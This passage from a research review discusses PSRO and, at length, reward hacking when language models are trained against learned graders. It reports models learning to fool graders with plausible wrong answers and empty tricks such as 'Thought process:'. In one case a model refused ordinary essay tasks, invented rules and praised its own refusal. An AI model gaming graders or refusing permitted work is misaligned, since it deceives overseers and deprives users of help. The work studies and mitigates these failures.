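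| Best-response step | Leduc, average | Leduc, worst loss | Rock-paper-scissors, average | Rock-paper-scissors, worst loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaEvolve | 49.3 | 4.4 | 50.5 | 25.2 |
| Written and revised | 43.8 | 9.8 | 99.3 | 31.6 |
| Written in one attempt | 40.4 | 19.6 | 130.2 | 66.7 |
| Reinforcement learning | 13.3 | 58.4 | −108.9 | 423.2 |

The worst loss shrinks as the best-response step gets stronger. After 20 rounds of population training, the reinforcement-learning version lost an average of 109 points a match at rock-paper-scissors, where an untrained player choosing at random would break even. Among the written programs, a stronger step meant lower average winnings in rock-paper-scissors. This is the familiar trade-off between exploiting weak opponents and staying safe, but it did not appear in Leduc.

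The comparison isn't a clean test of population training, because the language model's training data probably included strategies for rock-paper-scissors, as Hennes and colleagues acknowledge. The 4.4 figure is a lower bound on AlphaEvolve's exploitability in Leduc, because the opponent it did worst against there was the near-equilibrium program, not a best response.

One of Hennes and colleagues' results supports Lanctot and colleagues' worry about replying only to an equilibrium. The equilibrium often put nearly all its weight on the newest program. When the language model saw only the programs with substantial weight, it generally wrote worse strategies than when it saw the top five. Hennes and colleagues suggest that with a single opponent to study, the model wrote programs that beat that opponent but were brittle against the rest.

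### Cost and stopping rules

Each round of PSRO requires a full training run for every player, plus games to fill in the new row and column of the payoff table. Researchers have made this more efficient by training several strategies in parallel or by having all of them share one network. Normally, each player's new strategy learns from its own set of games. Bighashdel, Simão and Oliehoek (2026), in *Sample-Efficient Policy Space Response Oracles with Joint Experience Best Response*, reduce the number of games by recording one set, in which everyone plays the current mixtures, and training all the new strategies from it.

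This worked in Kuhn poker, where the recorded games cover every situation. In Leduc, exploitability stopped falling early, because players following the current mixtures rarely or never made some of the moves that a good response needs. Johanson and Bowling had met the same problem when they tried to model Orange from its games against itself. The remedy is to let the players depart from their mixtures while the games are being recorded. When they followed the partly trained new strategies half the time, the method came close to the accuracy of ordinary PSRO with half as many training games. Going back to separate training in every tenth round closed most of the remaining gap.

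The paper also proves a bound for this kind of recording. If players depart from their mixtures with probability δ, and each new strategy is within ε of a best response to the altered mixtures, then on termination no player can gain more than

ε + 2Rδ

by changing strategy, where R is the difference between the highest and lowest possible payoffs. At the setting that worked best, δ = 0.5, the bound is ε + R. No player could ever gain more than R anyway, so the theorem says nothing about the version that the experiments favour.

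Zhang and colleagues try to save rounds by choosing more carefully which strategies to add. They prove that, for any rule that bases the opponent mixture only on payoffs between strategies already in the population, and for any number N, there is a game with N strategies in which PSRO either never reaches an equilibrium or has to add every strategy first. In some of these games, a rule based on all the game's payoffs would need at most S + 2 rounds, where S is the number of strategies in the equilibrium mixture. With 100 strategies and an equilibrium that uses three of them, that is at most 5 rounds, compared with at least 99.

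Nobody can see all the payoffs in a large game, so Global PSRO relies on estimates. In each round it trains candidate responses to several different mixtures, estimates what the population exploitability would be after adding each one, and keeps the one with the lowest estimate. It also adds the strongest opponent it found while making that estimate. In Goofspiel this brought estimated population exploitability down to 0.046, compared with 0.193 for PSRO with an equilibrium mixture and 0.132 for the best of the other methods. Its budget included the games spent choosing between candidates. Picking a candidate at random instead removed most of the advantage. In Kuhn poker, which is so small that a few strategies represent it well, ordinary PSRO did about as well or slightly better.

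Most developers stop training either after a fixed number of rounds or when the trained response gains less than some threshold. Fixing the number of rounds is risky because the equilibrium mixture does not improve steadily. According to Bighashdel and colleagues' survey, its exploitability can keep rising until the last round, when the population finally contains a full equilibrium. *Anytime PSRO*, a variant from 2022, avoids this by using the population's least exploitable mixture instead of its equilibrium. In round 2 of the rock-paper-scissors example, it would play one-third rock and two-thirds paper, with an exploitability of 1/3, instead of all paper. Finding this mixture in a large game requires another search for strong opponents, which could also miss some.

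The threshold rule depends entirely on the quality of the trained response. Oliehoek and colleagues proposed calling a mixture that passes this test a *resource-bounded Nash equilibrium*, meaning that nobody could refute it with the resources available. A final check can at least use more resources than training did. In games with continuous movement, where exact best responses cannot feasibly be computed, Bighashdel, Simão and Oliehoek trained three new opponents for each agent from different random starts. They gave these opponents 100,000 practice games, twice the budget of a training round, and used the strongest one to measure exploitability.

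## Training a language model against one grader

As in poker, training against one fixed evaluator moves a system towards a best response to it. If a grader accepts some wrong answers, training against it makes those answers more common.

### How the score rises while quality stalls

Suppose a grader reads a mathematics problem and a proposed solution but has no answer key. Let a be the share of the model's answers that are right, F the share of wrong answers that the grader accepts (its false positives), and M the share of right answers that it rejects. The grader's acceptance rate then exceeds the model's true accuracy by

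(1 − a)·F − a·M.

In *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, Zhou (2026) trained Qwen3-4B, an open model with 4 billion parameters, to write answers that the same model would accept when asked to grade them. The model learned to write more convincing wrong answers, but its accuracy did not improve. Before training, it got 21% of school mathematics problems right, and as grader it accepted 65% of the wrong answers and 72% of all answers. After training, it got 20% right, and the grader accepted about 90% of the wrong answers and 94% of all answers.

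Since F cannot exceed 1, the gap between acceptance and accuracy cannot exceed 1 − a, the share of wrong answers, so it must be small when a model is nearly always right. Zhou deliberately kept accuracy low by making the model answer without first working through the problem. When the model was allowed to reason, it got about 84% right, and the gap after training was only 9 percentage points. The large gap is therefore a reason for concern about tasks that a model mostly fails.

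Choosing among finished answers can have the same effect without any training. Zhou had a smaller model write 16 programs for each of 120 coding problems and then grade them itself. With a single program per problem, the share the model accepted was 20 percentage points higher than the share that passed hidden tests. With the program it graded highest of the 16, the gap was 59 points, although the share that passed rose only from 27% to 29%.

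Reinforcement learning repeats this selection thousands of times. Most of these studies score a group of answers to each problem, often eight, and favour those above the group's average. If the grader accepts only one of the eight and that answer is wrong, the update favours it.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton gave the standard demonstration in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). They used one "gold" reward model to represent true preferences and trained other reward models, the "proxies", on its judgments. When they optimized a language model against a proxy, the proxy score kept rising, while the gold score rose at first and then fell. Researchers call this pattern *overoptimization*. It was less severe with larger proxies.

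### Small models trained on school mathematics

In October 2026 Wang reported a case in which performance did not improve even at first. Wang trained two small Qwen2.5 models, with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, against frozen graders that read the problem and solution and answered yes or no. The table shows results after 150 training steps for three graders from the same family and for a control that based the reward on the true answers. Accuracy is the share of 200 held-out problems that the model gets right when it always picks the most likely next word.

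| Reward from | Model | Answers accepted | Accuracy | Depth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B grader | 0.5B | 0.68 → 1.00 | 0.33 → 0.09 | 0.98 |
| 3B grader | 0.5B | 0.57 → 0.91 | 0.33 → 0.25 | 0.82 |
| 7B grader | 0.5B | 0.47 → 0.58 | 0.33 → 0.33 | 0.37 |
| True answers | 0.5B | – | 0.33 → 0.32 | – |
| 1.5B grader | 1.5B | 0.78 → 0.99 | 0.61 → 0.43 | 0.97 |
| 3B grader | 1.5B | 0.69 → 0.90 | 0.61 → 0.59 | 0.65 |
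| 7B grader | 1.5B | 0.66 → 0.78 | 0.61 → 0.61 | 0.41 |
| True answers | 1.5B | – | 0.61 → 0.65 | – |

*Depth* measures how much training has reduced the grader's ability to reject wrong answers. If the grader accepted a share F₀ of wrong answers at the start and later accepts a share F, the depth is (F − F₀)/(1 − F₀). It is 0 if the share has not changed and 1 if the grader now accepts every wrong answer.

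The control was needed because a model might fail to improve for reasons unrelated to the grader. On a larger test of 500 problems, training on true answers raised the 1.5B model's accuracy by 5.4 percentage points (95% interval 1.3 to 9.6), so the grader does explain why that model didn't gain when trained against it. The 0.5B model gained only 2.2 points from true answers, with an interval that includes zero, so its lack of progress can't be attributed to the grader. The graders probably did cause its losses, since it ended at 0.32 when trained on true answers but at 0.25 with the 3B grader and 0.09 with the 1.5B grader.

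Accuracy during training overstated the model's improvement. When the 0.5B model trained against the 3B grader, the accuracy of its training answers rose from 0.24 to a peak of 0.39. Those answers include some randomness, and training reduced it, so the model more often gave the answer that was already most likely. After 50 steps, its accuracy on held-out problems had risen by 13 points with random sampling, but the accuracy of its most likely answers had hardly changed.

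Most of the wrong answers that the graders accepted contained ordinary mistakes in fluent explanations. Of 220 that Wang examined, 127 set up the problem incorrectly and 54 contained an arithmetic error. The accepted wrong answers were no longer than the rejected ones.

More accurate graders were fooled less deeply. Wang measured a grader's accuracy by how often it scores a randomly chosen right answer above a randomly chosen wrong one. Across 12 pairings of model and grader, the rank correlation between this accuracy and how deeply the grader was fooled was −0.69, with an interval from −0.94 to −0.14. Within each of three families of graders, the larger one was fooled less. But size alone is a poor guide, because graders of 7 or 8 billion parameters from different families ended between 0.37 and 0.85.

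A rival explanation is that the gap in ability between grader and model determines how soon the model fools the grader. Wang had planned two comparisons to test this. In both, the grader with the larger advantage over its model was fooled sooner, 3.5 times sooner in one case, the opposite of what this explanation predicts. Still, 12 pairings are too few to separate the two explanations statistically.

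These models are tiny by current standards, and the graders had to answer without reasoning first. Wang tested one task with one prompt and only two to four runs per pairing, and almost every grader was at least as large as the model it graded. The experiments also left out the usual penalty for drifting from the starting model. They show that the failure happens in this setting and that a better grader reduces it, but they don't justify applying the figures to a frontier model.

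### Which weakness training finds

Most graders have several weaknesses, and a model in training does not necessarily find the worst one first. *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, published in November 2026, studied graders that have the reference answer but sometimes accept a non-answer, such as a lone opening brace or the words "Thought process:". Training can reward such a trick only if the model tries it. The researchers therefore multiplied the share of the model's answers that use a trick by the share of problems on which the grader accepts it. With 256 answers per training step, a trick that appears in 4% of answers and works 60% of the time earns about six rewards per step, while a trick that works 90% of the time but appears in only 0.3% of answers earns less than one.

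The researchers call this product *exposure*. In the 12 main runs where training exploited the grader, the first trick to spread was always the one with the highest exposure at the start. That trick was the one the grader accepted most often in only six of those runs, and the one the model used most often in only two. In the main runs, no trick with a starting exposure below about 1.9 rewards a step spread. In ten further runs, the researchers recorded their predictions before training and were right about the first trick in nine. Exposure predicts only the first trick to spread, though. In three of those ten runs, a second trick with a starting exposure between 0.89 and 1.46 later replaced the first, because the grader accepted it more often.

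All the exploitation happened on hard problems, where the vulnerable graders accepted only about a fifth of the answers. An accepted trick therefore scored far above its group's average and carried about 2.6 times as much weight in the training update as on easy problems.

The untrained model in this study produced the tricks in only 19 of 174,760 answers, so the researchers planted them in its fine-tuning data. This is a good test of which available trick prevails, but it doesn't show how often such tricks would arise in a real training run.

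A grader can get through one training run without being fooled simply because the model never tried an output that would fool it. Timbers and colleagues' chess adversary, which never won early on, may have failed for a similar reason. Chance also plays a part. When Zhou repeated the self-grading experiment five times with a different model, Gemma-3-12B, the model learned to fool the grader in three runs but not in the other two.

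### Do the same answers fool other graders?

A second grader will expose a model that has learned to fool only the grader it was trained against. But if the model's answers also fool other graders, a table of scores from different graders can look excellent while the model gets worse. Several 2026 studies have tested which of these happens by rescoring trained models with graders not used in training.

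*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) trained a 7B model on medical and scientific questions. GPT-4o-mini graded each answer against a *rubric*, a checklist of weighted criteria. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) trained models to follow general instructions, using graders that either gave a score immediately or reasoned first. *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) trained image-reading models to answer harmless questions and refuse risky ones, with a simple program as the grader.

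| Study | Training grader | Held-out graders | Exact check or human readers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhou, 4B model | Acceptance rises from 72% to 94% | Four other graders accept more of the wrong answers | Accuracy flat, 21% to 20% |
| Wang, 0.5B model, 3B grader | Acceptance rises from 57% to 91% | One other grader is partly fooled | Accuracy falls from 33% to 25% |
| Mahmoud and colleagues | Score rises to the end | Three stronger models: score levels off | – |
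| Liu and colleagues, immediate scores | Score reaches the maximum | gpt-oss-120b: score falls | – |
| Liu and colleagues, reasoning first | Score nearly reaches the maximum | gpt-oss-120b and GPT-4.1: high scores | Readers find needless refusals |
| Yao and colleagues, 2B model | Score rises | Qwen3-VL-235B: score falls | – |

In three of the six rows, the held-out graders reveal the problem clearly. In the others they are partly or completely fooled.

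Zhou's results allow the closest comparison, because five graders scored the same answers and an exact check had already identified the wrong ones. The last column gives Wang's measure of depth, calculated from Zhou's figures.

| Grader | Wrong answers accepted before training | After training | Depth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, the training grader | 0.65 | 0.91 | 0.73 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.59 | 0.83 | 0.60 |
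| Qwen3-14B | 0.57 | 0.77 | 0.46 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 0.76 | 0.92 | 0.65 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.48 | 0.57 | 0.17 |

Google's Gemma was fooled almost as deeply as the training grader, though the model had never trained against it. Meta's Llama was fooled much less. Wang also found only partial transfer to a Llama grader, with a depth between 0.07 and 0.36 for answers that had fooled the 3B and 7B Qwen graders, and almost none for answers that had fooled the 1.5B one. Llama's low figure in Zhou's table is less reassuring than it looks, because Llama also accepted fewer correct answers after training. It accepted right answers 27 percentage points more often than wrong ones before training, but only 8 points more often afterwards.

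Liu and colleagues found the most extreme case of transfer. They used a large open model, gpt-oss-120b, as the gold standard and trained smaller graders to reproduce its scores. Models trained against graders that scored without reasoning first soon received top scores from those graders, while their scores from gpt-oss-120b kept falling, much as in Gao's experiments. Using a larger grader only delayed this. With graders that reasoned before scoring, the scores from gpt-oss-120b rose too, slowly for the first 700 to 1,000 steps and then quickly.

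The researchers read the answers of one of these models, an 8B Llama, and found that it had stopped doing the tasks. Asked for a short essay about personal habits, it refused, invented a rule against writing such essays, and added a note praising its own refusal. They inspected more than 100 examples, and it did something similar in all of them. They rewrote gpt-oss-120b's instructions several times to warn against the trick, but the trick kept working.

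The trick also worked on GPT-4.1, the grader in the public benchmark Arena-Hard. The model scored 89.6% in creative writing, ahead of Gemini 2.5 and just behind OpenAI's o3. It scored only 39.1% on the benchmark's hard prompts, but a version trained to win side-by-side comparisons scored 86.2%, level with o3. Anyone relying on two graders and a well-known benchmark would have concluded that the training was very successful.

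The similarity between graders probably explains part of this. The reasoning graders had learned by imitating gpt-oss-120b's written reasoning, so they may have picked up its weaknesses. When Liu and colleagues left out that imitation, the trained models fooled only their own graders. But similarity cannot explain all of it, because GPT-4.1 had no role in training the graders.

Human readers caught what the graders missed here, but people can also be fooled. Zhou cites Wen and colleagues (2025), who found that training on human feedback taught models to mislead the people evaluating them.

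### Weaknesses that graders share

Zhou argues that graders share a weakness because, without an answer key, they all judge a finished solution by how plausible it looks, and a plausible mistake looks right to most models. Telling the grader to recompute the answer did not help much; it still accepted 72% of the trained model's wrong answers.

When the grader had to write down its own answer before using the proposed one, it accepted 1.2% of wrong answers, down from 72%. It was the same grader, and it could still see the full proposed solution. A grader that works independently and accepts only exact matches can accept a wrong answer only by making the same mistake itself, so its false-positive rate can't be higher than its own error rate on those problems, which was about 7%. The 72% rate is far above that limit, which shows that the grader was copying from the proposed solution under the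 earlier instruction.

Zhou also trained the model against a stricter version, in which the grader solved the problem without seeing the proposed solution. In three runs, the grader accepted none of about 380 wrong answers. The score was no longer misleading, but the model's accuracy stayed flat.

The method needs a grader that can solve the task and an answer that can be matched exactly, so it doesn't directly help with essays or medical advice. On the coding problems, it narrowed the gap between acceptance and test results from 38 to 23 points for an 8B grader, but it made a 1.7B grader slightly worse because most of that grader's own solutions were wrong.

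For open-ended answers, Mahmoud and colleagues separated two kinds of failure. In the first, the grader misapplies its rubric. When the training grader, GPT-4o-mini, began giving the model credit for a criterion, they had three stronger models, from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, check that credit. On medical questions, the share of new credit that all three rejected rose from 39% to 65% during training. With a stronger training grader, gpt-oss-120b, the share stayed between 15% and 21%. The weaker grader made about seven times as many errors, but both made nearly the same kinds, such as giving full credit when an answer met only part of a criterion. This again suggests that the graders share a weakness, which the stronger one has to a lesser degree.

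In the second kind of failure, the rubric itself is incomplete. After training against the stronger grader on medical questions, the three checking models preferred the trained model's answers on 86% of prompts when they used the rubric. When they compared the answers without it, they preferred the untrained model's answers on 78%. The trained model's answers were more complete but also less accurate, less relevant and much longer. About 90% of the rubrics' weight went to things an answer should contain and less than 9% to errors and other faults, so adding material nearly always raised the score. More graders with the same rubric would not reveal this, since all three checking models used it when they preferred the worse answers.

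Yao and colleagues compared the effects of improving the reward and using a larger model. With their crudest reward, which mostly gave credit for refusing, the held-out grader classed 43% of a 2B model's answers as reward hacking, compared with 18% for a 32B model. But it still judged 55% of the 32B model's answers to be worse than before reinforcement learning. With a reward that compared answers with a reference, the 32B model's figures fell to 12% for reward hacking and 26% for worse answers.

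### Limiting the optimization

If a grader is reliable only for answers like those the model first gave, a KL penalty may help by keeping the model close to its starting point, but the evidence for it is mixed. Liu and colleagues added the penalty when training models against graders that scored answers immediately, and the models still learned to exploit the graders.

Poker's restricted Nash response also holds a strategy back, but by training against a worst-case opponent some of the time. The KL penalty includes no such opponent and only limits how far the model moves, and a small move may be enough to reach a weakness. Wang measured this distance in *nats*, the unit of KL divergence, at the point where depth reached 0.3. The 0.5B model had moved 5 to 7 nats when training against the 3B grader, and the 1.5B model had moved 14 to 16 against the 7B grader. A limit of 10 nats would have stopped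 the 1.5B model before that point, but not the 0.5B model.

Another option is to stop training early, but that requires knowing when to stop. In Mahmoud and colleagues' runs, the training grader's score peaked at or near the final checkpoint, so tracking it would not have shown when to stop early. On HealthBench, a separate set of medical conversations with criteria written by physicians, the model trained against GPT-4o-mini scored highest at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450.

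Mahmoud and colleagues also found a signal that needs no second grader. They have the model write answers with the rubric in view, then measure how much less likely it would have been to write the same answers without seeing the rubric. This difference shrinks as the model absorbs the rubric's criteria. In all four main runs, it was smallest within 100 steps of the point where the three stronger models' score peaked. The signal can therefore substitute for that score without running the stronger models, but the problem with the rubric still applies, because both measures depend on the rubric.

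Early stopping fails when the held-out grader has the same weakness as the training grader. In Liu and colleagues' experiments with reasoning graders, the held-out grader, gpt-oss-120b, still gave the model high scores at the end of training, when the model was refusing to do its tasks. A developer who chose the checkpoint with the best held-out score could have chosen one of the worst models.

Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, restrict the kind of solution that training finds, without keeping the model near its starting point. They assume that true quality changes gradually between similar answers. If a grader's score jumps sharply between two nearly identical answers, it must then be wrong about at least one of them. Their method steers the model away from such places by maximizing

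J − γ‖∇J‖²,

where J is the average score, ∇J is its slope with respect to the model's parameters, and γ sets the strength of the penalty. The algorithm estimates the extra term by calculating the slope a second time after a small change to the parameters.

Ackermann and colleagues tested the penalty on a 0.5B model learning school mathematics from a 1.5B grader that had the true answers. In ordinary training, the slope rose suddenly just as the model began to exploit the grader, and true accuracy collapsed. The penalty prevented the collapse, and they report that it did better than a KL penalty across their experiments. Their proof covers continuous actions but not text, and they do not claim that the method avoids places where the score is wrong but flat. The plausible mistakes in Zhou's experiments could be an example, since graders from different companies accept them.

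*Rubric Dropout* (2026) instead randomly leaves out some of the rubric's criteria during training, which reduced reward hacking as measured by a stronger grader from another model family. This makes it harder for the model to rely on any one criterion, but it can't add criteria missing from the rubric.

### When the grader itself is overfitted

Developers also tune graders, usually to agree with human scores on a sample of answers, and this tuning can raise the measured agreement without making the grader better. Wahi (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle*, describes a system in which a second language model repeatedly rewrites a grader's instructions and keeps the version that best matches the reference scores. For a grader of code quality, the gains levelled off over six rounds. Senior engineers had supplied the reference scores for only 15 of the 54 code directories, and a model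 calibrated to their scores had labelled the rest, so the grader could match the reference scores more closely partly by repeating that model's mistakes.

In an early prototype, the second model replaced the grader's entire scoring guide with a placeholder. The grader's replies then contained no scores, so the surrounding software filled in a 3 out of 5 for everything. A constant 3 was closer to the human average than the original scores had been, so the average error fell from 0.96 to 0.92 and the system adopted the placeholder as an improvement.

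Even a real gain in agreement may not make a grader safer to train against. Liu and colleagues trained two versions of a 4B reasoning grader that agreed with gpt-oss-120b almost equally well, at 85.9 and 85.1 on a scale where 100 is perfect. Only the models trained against the first version earned high scores from gpt-oss-120b.

*Which Loopholes Get Found?* describes a grader that fine-tuning made both more accurate and easier to exploit. It graded the model's ordinary answers with 97.9% accuracy, compared with 93.3% for the original grader. But it accepted a lone opening brace as correct on 63% of problems, compared with 13% for the original. When trained on hard problems, the model exploited the fine-tuned grader in all three runs and the original in one.

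## Training against several graders at once

If a model learns to exploit one grader's mistakes, an obvious remedy is to have several graders score each answer and train on the average. An answer that one grader overrates then gets a lower score, unless the others overrate it too. How much this helps depends on how often the graders make the same mistakes.

### What averaging removes

Suppose J graders score answers on the same scale. Each score is the answer's true quality plus an error. The errors average zero, each has variance s², and the average correlation between two graders' errors is r. The average error is the sum of J errors divided by J, so its variance is the sum of all their variances and covariances divided by J². There are J variances of s² and J(J − 1) covariances that average rs², which gives

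s²(1/J + r(J − 1)/J).

Dividing s² by this variance gives the panel's *effective size*, the number of independent graders whose average would be equally accurate:

J/(1 + (J − 1)r).

Five graders with a correlation r of 0.5 have an effective size of about 1.7. Adding more graders at that correlation raises the effective size towards a limit of 1/r, which is 2, so even a hundred graders have an effective size of only 1.98.

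Training makes the remaining error more harmful, because it favours the highest-scoring answers, and those tend to be the ones the graders overrate. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, analyse a simple case in which a model writes K answers and the one with the highest average score wins. They assume that large errors are no more common than in a normal distribution. The winner's score can't overstate its quality by more than the largest of the K average errors. If v is the variance of the average error, then for any positive number λ the expected value of that largest error is at most

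(log K)/λ + λv/2.

This holds because e^(λ × largest error) is at most the sum of e^(λ × error) over all K errors, and each term in that sum averages at most e^(λ²v/2). Choosing the λ that minimizes the bound gives √(2v log K), where log is the natural logarithm. The table shows the result for K = 1,000 and s = 1.

| Graders | Variance of the average error | Bound on expected overstatement |
|---|---|---|
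| One | 1 | 3.7 |
| Five, correlation 0.5 | 0.6 | 2.9 |
| Five, independent | 0.2 | 1.7 |

The bound grows slowly with K, the number of answers to choose from. At K = 100,000, the correlated panel's bound is 3.7, the same as a single grader's at K = 1,000. The independent panel's bound doesn't reach 3.7 until K = 10¹⁵.

The actual overstatement can be well below the bound. In Afrin and Shihab's simulations with normally distributed errors, the average overstatement never exceeded 56% of the bound. But in reinforcement learning the model also changes what it writes, and it may move towards answers on which the graders' errors are larger. The bound is not guaranteed to hold if that happens.

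### What disagreement can't show

Developers might hope to catch overrated answers by looking for cases where the graders disagree. To see why this can fail, split each grader's error into a part c that all the graders share and an independent part u of its own. The average error then has variance

Var(c) + Var(u)/J.

If disagreement is the variance of the scores around their own average, its expected value is

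Var(u)·(J − 1)/J.

The error that the graders share does not appear in the second formula, because adding the same amount to every score does not change the differences between them. Disagreement among the graders therefore measures only the errors that averaging already reduces.

Suppose three graders each give an answer 8 out of 10. Its true quality may be 8, or it may be 5, with all three graders overrating it by 3. The scores are the same in both cases, so no calculation based on them can distinguish the two. Distinguishing them requires information from outside the panel, such as a known correct answer, the result of running a program or a careful reading by a person.

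The outside check can also be wrong, and its errors look like errors that the graders share. If researchers use a stronger model as the check and it underrates an answer by 2 points, every grader on the panel will seem to have overrated that answer by 2. Afrin and Shihab prove that two checks can correct for this if their errors are independent of each other and of the panel's. Such checks may be hard to find. When Afrin and Shihab compared two held-out graders from different model families, the rank correlation between the graders' scores was 0.42 on school mathematics and −0.21 on open-ended prompts.

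### How often graders err together

In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) measured these correlations for nine models from seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. In two of the tasks, MNLI and SNLI, the models judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. In AlphaNLI they choose the more plausible of two explanations, and in RewardBench they choose the better of two responses to a prompt. The last column gives an estimate of how accurate the majority vote would be if graders with the same individual error rates made their mistakes independently.

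| Task | Effective size | Majority of nine | Best single grader | If independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 2.2 | 72.0% | 71.8% | 94.0% |
| SNLI | 2.4 | 77.7% | 84.2% | 91.7% |
| AlphaNLI | 2.5 | 88.7% | 91.2% | 96.3% |
| RewardBench | 2.0 | 92.7% | 95.5% | 99.5% |

Nine graders were equivalent to between 2.0 and 2.5 independent ones. On MNLI, the average correlation between graders was 0.39, so even an unlimited number of similar graders would be equivalent to only about 2.6 independent ones. All nine agreed on 319 of the 1,000 MNLI questions and were wrong on 9.1% of those, compared with about 0.02% if their errors had been independent.

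Choosing graders from different companies reduced their correlation only slightly. On MNLI, the average correlation was 0.44 for two models from the same company and 0.39 for two from different companies. The most correlated pair was Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, at 0.60. Asking the graders to reason step by step raised the average correlation to 0.46. The best stable method of weighting the votes closed only 11% of the gap between the majority vote and the independent estimate.

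For the first three tasks, the right answer is whatever most of 100 people chose, so some of the shared errors may be reasonable readings of ambiguous sentences. Ambiguity can't explain all of them, because the effective size was still only 2.7 on MNLI questions where at least 80% of people agreed, and RewardBench has fixed answers. The comparison with the best single grader is a little unfair to panels, because developers need the right answers to know which grader is best. On MNLI, the majority vote beat the average grader by about 4.5 percentage points, so a panel protects against picking a bad grader.

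These graders made yes-or-no choices or picked from a few labels. Afrin and Shihab found something similar for reward models, which give numerical scores. A panel of four reward models from three model families had an effective size of about 1.5. But they measured the panel's errors against another learned grader, so the true figure is somewhat higher if that grader's errors were independent of the panel's.

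### Panels in training

In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) tested whether panels of reward models are harder to exploit. They trained five copies of a language model from scratch on general text, varying only the random seed, and made five reward models from each copy. They then compared panels drawn from different copies with panels drawn from a single copy, using each panel's average score to pick the best of several summaries of Reddit posts. A larger reward model scored the chosen summary above one from the starting model 90% of the time for panels from different copies, 87.3% for panels from the same copy, and 85.3% for a single reward model.

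Reinforcement learning exposed weaknesses that even the more varied panels shared. When Eisenstein and colleagues trained an assistant to be helpful, about half its answers became lists, although lists made up only about 8% of both the preferred and the rejected answers in the preference data. Training for good summaries doubled their length, while training for factual accuracy made summaries shorter and removed many of the numbers. Every member of the panel rewarded each of these changes. Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that training can push a model towards answers unlike any in the preference data, where all the reward models err in the same direction. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) proves that when the members of a panel share a bias, training still converges, but to the model that is best according to the biased average.

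Newer language models have the same problem. In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026), Rentschler and Roberts trained a 4B model on school mathematics using a grader that had no answer key. The reward was the log probability that the grader would answer "yes" when asked whether the model's answer was correct. When the model graded itself, its accuracy rose from about 30% to over 90%, almost as fast as when the reward was based on the true answers. But when training continued well beyond that point, the reward kept rising while accuracy collapsed, and the solutions filled up with stock claims that the answer had to be correct.

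The researchers then averaged the rewards from four graders: the model itself, Llama, SmolLM3 and Mistral. The reward rose more smoothly, but accuracy still collapsed late in training. The model had found stock phrases that most of the graders accepted.

A small amount of outside information did help. Rentschler and Roberts returned to a single grader and showed it the true answer to some of the problems. Accuracy stayed stable when they did this for 10% of problems and declined only slightly when they did it for 1%. The logarithm may help explain why so few known answers were enough. It penalizes the model far more for a confident "no" than it rewards it for a slightly more confident "yes", so the problems with known answers can have a large influence on training.

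Graders can also share a tendency to reject right answers. *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home* found this with questions about the capitals of former states, such as Yugoslavia. Its graders had to be strict because the model never learned to say "I don't know" from lenient ones, but strict graders rejected many correct answers about former states. The 750 training questions included only twelve such capitals that the model answered correctly, and a majority vote of five strict graders rejected ten or eleven of them. After training against this panel, the study's two models refused to answer 85% and 95% of the questions about former capitals that they had previously got right, though none of those questions had appeared in training. Training against one strict grader had produced refusal rates between 53% and 98%, so the panel was no improvement.

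The models could still name the capitals. When the researchers blocked the words "I don't know", models trained against single graders correctly answered at least 90% of the questions they had refused. The problem appeared only when the researchers counted refusals separately for each kind of question, not in overall accuracy or the overall refusal rate.

One alternative used no outside grader. Before training, the researchers sampled 32 answers to each question from the model and treated an answer as correct if at least 20 of the samples agreed on it. Models trained this way refused only 9% and 11% of the questions about former capitals they knew, and on average they did almost as well as models trained with the answer key. But the method depends on the model being reasonably calibrated, and it did noticeably worse than training with the answer key on one set of questions where the model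 was often confidently wrong.

### Taking the lowest score

A panel can use its lowest score instead of its average, so that an answer has to satisfy every grader. This works well against a trick if at least one grader is immune to it. In *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) submitted empty answers to graders that had the correct answer for comparison. The table shows how often each grader accepted them on questions from a range of subjects.

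| Answer | Llama 3 70B | Qwen2.5 72B | GPT-4o | OpenAI o1 | Claude 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A colon | 77.2% | 49.2% | 4.7% | 0.4% | 1.0% |
| "Thought process:" | 73.0% | 67.0% | 28.9% | 3.4% | 0.5% |
| "Solution" | 69.6% | 69.2% | 22.2% | 1.6% | 0.9% |

Llama and Qwen come from different companies, but their acceptance rates for "Thought process:" add up to 140%, so on at least 40% of the questions both must have accepted it. A majority vote of Llama, Qwen and GPT-4o would therefore accept it at least that often. If Claude were added, averaging the four scores would still give "Thought process:" an average reward of 0.42, while using the lowest of the four would reward it on at most 0.5% of questions.

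*Which Loopholes Get Found?* reports similarly large differences among seven open graders. One, xVerify, accepted each of 14 kinds of empty answer on at most 0.4% of problems.

When the lowest score is used, a good answer fails if even one grader wrongly rejects it. If five independent graders each wrongly reject 10% of right answers, 41% of right answers will get at least one rejection. The example of the former capitals shows what a model can learn from such rejections when they fall mostly on one kind of question. Using the lowest score also doesn't correct an error that every grader makes.

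Neither rule has clearly done better in experiments. Eisenstein and colleagues found that the average usually did best or close to it. The lowest score was worse overall, though it did slightly better for summaries with smaller reward models. Coste and colleagues reported in 2023 that cautious rules could greatly reduce exploitation, especially when the preference data contained many wrong labels. Afrin and Shihab compared several rules for choosing among 32 solutions to each of 120 mathematics problems. The average of five graders picked a correct solution for 12 problems, the lowest score for 13 and the best single grader for 9. This was a weak test because only about 3% of the solutions were correct.

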